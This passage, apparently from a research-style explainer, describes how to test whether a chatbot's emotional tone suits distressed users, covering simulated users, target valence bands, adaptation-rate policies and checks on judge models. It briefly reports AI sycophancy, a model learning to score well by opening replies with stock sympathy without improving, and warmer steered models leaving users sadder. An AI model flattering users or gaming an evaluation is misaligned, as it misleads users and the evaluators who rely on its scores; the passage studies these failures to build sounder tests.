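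Even a simulator that pushes back as often as people do may do so at the wrong moments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's opinion, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. When real users replied, they pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold.

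Two Claude models distinguished challenges from endorsements about as much as people did, but they pushed back far more often after both. The GPT simulator behaved more realistically when told to use only what the user had shown they knew and to react to whether the assistant agreed, though it may just have been following the instruction.

Huang studied opinions, but a tester could run the same comparison for tone. The tester would collect real replies, some much calmer than the user's message and some about as agitated. If people's next messages are calmer after the calm replies but the simulator's are not, the simulator is unsuitable. The tester should compare whole collections of conversations, because *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that judging simulated dialogues one at a time can miss patterns that separate them from real ones. Its comparison across 16 kinds of chatbot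 task also found that simulated users may make a chatbot look better than it is.

It makes sense to use both recordings, which give comparable tracking slopes, and simulated conversations, which can reveal gradual drift. A smaller set of live conversations with people would show how far to trust the simulated ones.

### Scoring replies against a target band

Suppose a fitting valence for the assistant is between 0.2 and 0.5 times the valence of a distressed user. If the user's valence is -0.8, the fitting band runs from -0.40 to -0.16. A reply inside the band has a departure of 0. Otherwise, the departure is the reply's valence minus the nearest edge of the band, so a negative number means the reply is too gloomy and a positive number means it is too cheerful.

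| Exchange | User valence | Target band | A's departure | B's departure | C's departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.2 | -0.10 to -0.04 | -0.10 | +0.74 | 0 |
| 2 | -0.5 | -0.25 to -0.10 | -0.25 | +0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | -0.8 | -0.40 to -0.16 | -0.40 | +0.86 | 0 |
| 4 | -0.6 | -0.30 to -0.12 | -0.30 | +0.82 | 0 |
| Mean | | | -0.26 | +0.81 | 0 |

Version A, which echoes the student's panic, is too negative by 0.26 on average. Version B, which is always cheerful, is too positive by 0.81. Version C, which acknowledges the distress and stays steady, is inside the band every time. A's perfect match with the student counts as an error under this score, but not under the plain distance between the speakers.

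The limits of 0.2 and 0.5 are only examples. With limits of 0.6 and 1, A would pass in every exchange and C would fail in every one. Unless the limits in a real test come from human ratings, the test will only reproduce the tester's taste.

Arousal needs a different rule, because replying with half a calm user's arousal isn't obviously better than matching it. For panic, a tester might try a fixed band from 0.2 to 0.4. C would stay inside the band, while A would exceed it by an average of 0.25 and B by 0.30. B would then have the worst score, even though its arousal is closer to the student's than C's is.

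As with signed gaps, departures in opposite directions can cancel in the mean, so the tester should also report the share of replies outside the band and the largest departure in each direction. The sign's meaning depends on the user's situation. A negative departure means the reply is too gloomy when the user is distressed, but not enthusiastic enough when the user has good news.

A proportional band becomes very narrow when the user is close to neutral. In the first exchange it is only 0.06 wide, and C is exactly on its edge, so a tiny scoring error would make C fail. A minimum width based on the instrument's usual error would prevent this. Arousal probably needs a larger margin than valence. *PAIR* (2026) tested an agent that infers users' emotions during conversation and found that its estimates correlated at 0.681 with people's own ratings of valence, but less strongly with their ratings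 of arousal.

A reply can also fall inside the band and still be poor. "That is unfortunate. The rules are on the website" might have a valence of -0.2, which would pass in three of the four exchanges. In a useful check for such replies, Pulipaka and colleagues have a judge assess whether the reply would still address the person who shared the feeling if its warm words were removed. A test of register needs separate scores for whether a reply addresses the person and whether it agrees with mistaken beliefs.

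*AV-EMO-Reasoning* (Zhou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest published precedent for a band. It tested three older models that can see and hear the user, and scored separately how well they followed the user's emotion and how well they moved toward a balanced state when that emotion was extreme. In artificial multi-turn conversations, the models scored 0.62 to 0.73 for following and 0.04 to 0.16 for balance. Reference replies written by GPT-4 scored 0.75 and 0.39, so the models fell much further short on balance. But the overall score averages both abilities with a score for smoothness, so a model can make up for poor balance by mirroring more. A band prevents this because a reply that mirrors too much falls outside it.

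The departures still need baselines. Human replies to the same messages would show how often an ordinary person stays within the band. The tester could also swap in the assistant's replies to other users in the same situation. If those replies stay within the band just as often, the assistant's usual tone suits the situation, but it isn't adjusting that tone to the individual. That may be good enough for routine requests, though probably not for a conversation that moves from mild disappointment to panic.

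### Who should set the band

A tester could set the band from what users prefer, what skilled people do, or how users fare later. Lubrano and colleagues chose users' preferences, which reflect differences between people, and only the user can tell us whether a reply felt cold or patronising. Lv and colleagues chose the psychologists' standard, which guards against flattery, but a professional style suits some users better than others, and its use by professionals doesn't prove that it helps.

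In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues show how preferences and later outcomes can conflict. They altered a Llama model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" (showing personality, humour and interest in a bond with the user). In a four-week trial, they assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version on weekdays.

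At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. People who talked with the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. A band based on first impressions would therefore have allowed too much of this behaviour. People liked the moderately relationship-seeking versions best, which supports looking for a range instead of assuming that more is better. However, the trial varied many things besides register, and an assistant can match a user's sadness without telling jokes or seeking a bond.

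Outcomes sound like the best standard, but short-term ones are easy to misread. Pang and colleagues calculate distress recovery from the user's valence in one message, v(t), and the next, v(t+1):

|min(v(t), 0)| - |min(v(t+1), 0)|

A positive result means that the user has become less negative. The student's results are -0.3, -0.3 and +0.2, mainly because the student reads the course rules and then learns about the resit. The replies might not have caused any of these changes. Outcomes a week later matter more, but they are expensive to collect and even harder to trace to one reply.

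In the failed-exam example, each standard could favour a different version. A student who wants someone to share their misery might prefer A, whereas a psychologist would probably choose C. B might score well on the mood of the student's next message if its cheerfulness briefly distracts them. A reasonable compromise is to start with users' ratings, have skilled people exclude registers they consider risky, and check the result with a smaller long-term trial. If a popular register leaves people worse off in the trial, that finding should count for more than the users' initial ratings.

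To collect the ratings, the tester could write several versions of each reply with the same facts and advice but different valence or arousal. People in the situation would rate each version as too negative, about right or too positive, and separately as too calm, about right or too agitated. The band would cover the versions that most people rated about right.

The band's width should reflect how much people disagree. The three annotators in Lubrano and colleagues' test agreed only moderately about what users had wanted (kappa between 0.38 and 0.51). A narrow band based on a few raters would make ordinary differences in taste count as errors by the assistant.

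### How quickly the tone should change

An assistant could stay inside the band and still seem unstable if its manner changed with every message. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people in the United States chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot. Some got a chatbot that kept a steady, friendly style, while others got one that received new style instructions at every turn, based on their last five messages. People were more satisfied with the steady chatbot and even rated it more adaptive (4.14 against 3.74 out of 5).

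The two versions had about the same average language style matching, so matching may not have caused the difference. The changing instructions could have made the replies worse in other ways, and the differences in rapport and trust weren't statistically reliable. The experiment also varied style rather than emotional register. Still, it suggests that people may not notice or value adaptation that shows up in a score.

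Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, used logs from the same project to compare rules for how quickly a chatbot adapts. Brandt described each message with eight features, such as informality and sentence length. Only two of them, sentiment and the frequency of emotional words, concern emotion. If b(t) is the chatbot's style at turn t and u(t) is the user's, the simplest policy copies the user completely:

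b(t) = u(t)

A smoothing policy moves only part of the way from the chatbot's previous style:

b(t) = (1 - α) × b(t-1) + α × u(t)

With α at 0.5, it moves halfway. A cap limits each change to 0.25 on the standardised scale, and a "dead band" ignores differences of 0.1 or less. Brandt also combined smoothing with the cap.

Synchrony was the cosine similarity between the chatbot's style and the user's, and stability was the similarity between the chatbot's style in one turn and the next. Compared with complete copying, smoothing with a cap raised stability from 0.542 to 0.878 and lowered synchrony by 17%, from 1 to 0.829. It also reduced the share of turns in which the chatbot switched between formal, neutral and informal language from 25.4% to 9.2%. In three public collections of dialogue, synchrony fell by 10% in conversations about emotional situations, 19% in everyday conversations and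 45% in chats between people playing assigned characters.

The 17% probably understates how much less the chatbot matches the user, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors it compares. The chatbot starts at its average style, which is zero on every standardised feature. Its first step points exactly toward the user's style and gets a synchrony of 1, even if the cap stops it after a small fraction of the distance.

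These figures also describe the style each policy specifies, not the replies a model writes. When GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote replies under instructions to copy the user, their estimated synchrony was only 0.00 and 0.04. Smoothing with a cap still made their replies more stable, by 0.131 and 0.163. But Brandt replayed old user messages, so users couldn't react to the policies, and nobody rated the results. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which policy people would like or benefit from.

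Applying the idea to emotion also shows why a cap can't replace a band. Suppose an assistant starts with a valence of 0 and moves halfway toward the student's valence with each reply, but by no more than 0.1. Its valences would be -0.1, -0.2, -0.3 and -0.4. The first three are the same as C's. In the fourth exchange, the student is starting to recover, but the assistant becomes gloomier and falls 0.1 outside the band. A cap slows convergence but doesn't limit how far it goes, so if the student stayed at -0.8, the assistant would eventually converge on that value. One of Brandt's other policies limits how far the chatbot may move from its usual style, which is closer to what a band does.

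### Finding errors in the test

A judge model may favor a certain tone, either by default or because of its instructions. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) instructs its judge to consider whether a reply provides "positive emotional value" and to interpret this generously. Version B could score well under those instructions. To check a judge that scores register, the tester can place the same reply after a cheerful message and after a desperate one. The judge should give the reply the same valence and arousal scores both times, even though the reply's departure from the band will change.

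The judge also needs checking against human labels on conversations not used to design it. During development, Pulipaka and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels at 0.75 for sycophancy (1 would be perfect agreement) and 0.70 for response to feelings. On held-out conversations, agreement fell to 0.63 and 0.66, which is still good, since people agreed with each other at about 0.60. The sample should include late turns, since the models that Lubrano and colleagues tested correctly predicted users' judgments of a reply's behaviour 86.6% of the time in the first third of a conversation and 83.2% in the last.

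Cultural norms could make a band wrong even when the scores are right. The raters for *Sympatheia* and the participants in Lubrano and colleagues' test were all in the United States, and warmth that seems natural there might feel intrusive elsewhere. A tester can collect separate ratings in each language and country, using situations that local people have checked, and see whether the bands overlap. Bilingual readers should also score a sample of messages, because an apparent cultural difference could come from an instrument that works better in English.

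Irony causes errors in scoring the user's messages. If an instrument scores the student's "Great, just how I wanted to spend August" as sincere, the test will set the band for a happy user. The tester can pair ironic messages with sincere versions of the same complaints and have people label both. If the instrument gives the ironic version a much higher valence than the sincere one, the tester should use people's scores for ironic messages or analyse those messages separately.

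*Empathic Prompting* recommends a gentle observation and a question when a user's words and facial expressions disagree. A similar question may be the best reply when an assistant can't tell whether a written message is ironic, so the test shouldn't automatically penalise that reply for sounding neutral.

Developers could also train a model to get a good score without making it better to talk to. It might learn to begin every reply with "That's frightening" and then continue as before. Pulipaka and colleagues warn against using their judge to train models for this reason, and Lubrano and colleagues ask developers not to train on their conversations.

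Improving a model's score on one measure can make it do worse on another. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritise accuracy, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to respond properly to feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that covered both goals reduced sycophancy to 24.9% without increasing the other failures, though the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules. A tester can look for such problems by keeping some test situations secret, scoring replies with a second instrument, and having people rate a sample from each new model. If departures from the band shrink but people's ratings don't improve, the model has probably learned to score well without responding better.

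People's ratings are also the final check on the band. In new conversations, users should find replies with positive departures too cheerful and replies with negative departures too gloomy. A plausible formula doesn't guarantee that they will. In the multi-turn conversations from *AV-EMO-Reasoning*, one model's replies scored 0.161 for balance and the reference replies scored 0.385, yet people rated the two sets almost equally for how well their emotions suited the user, at 0.850 and 0.860.

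A stronger validation would randomly assign distressed people to assistants that give the same information and advice in different registers. One assistant would stay inside the band, one would match the user's tone completely and one would stay neutral. The researchers would ask people how they felt right afterwards, the next day and a week later. If the assistant inside the band did no better than the others, the researchers would need to revise the band or stop treating departures from it as errors.
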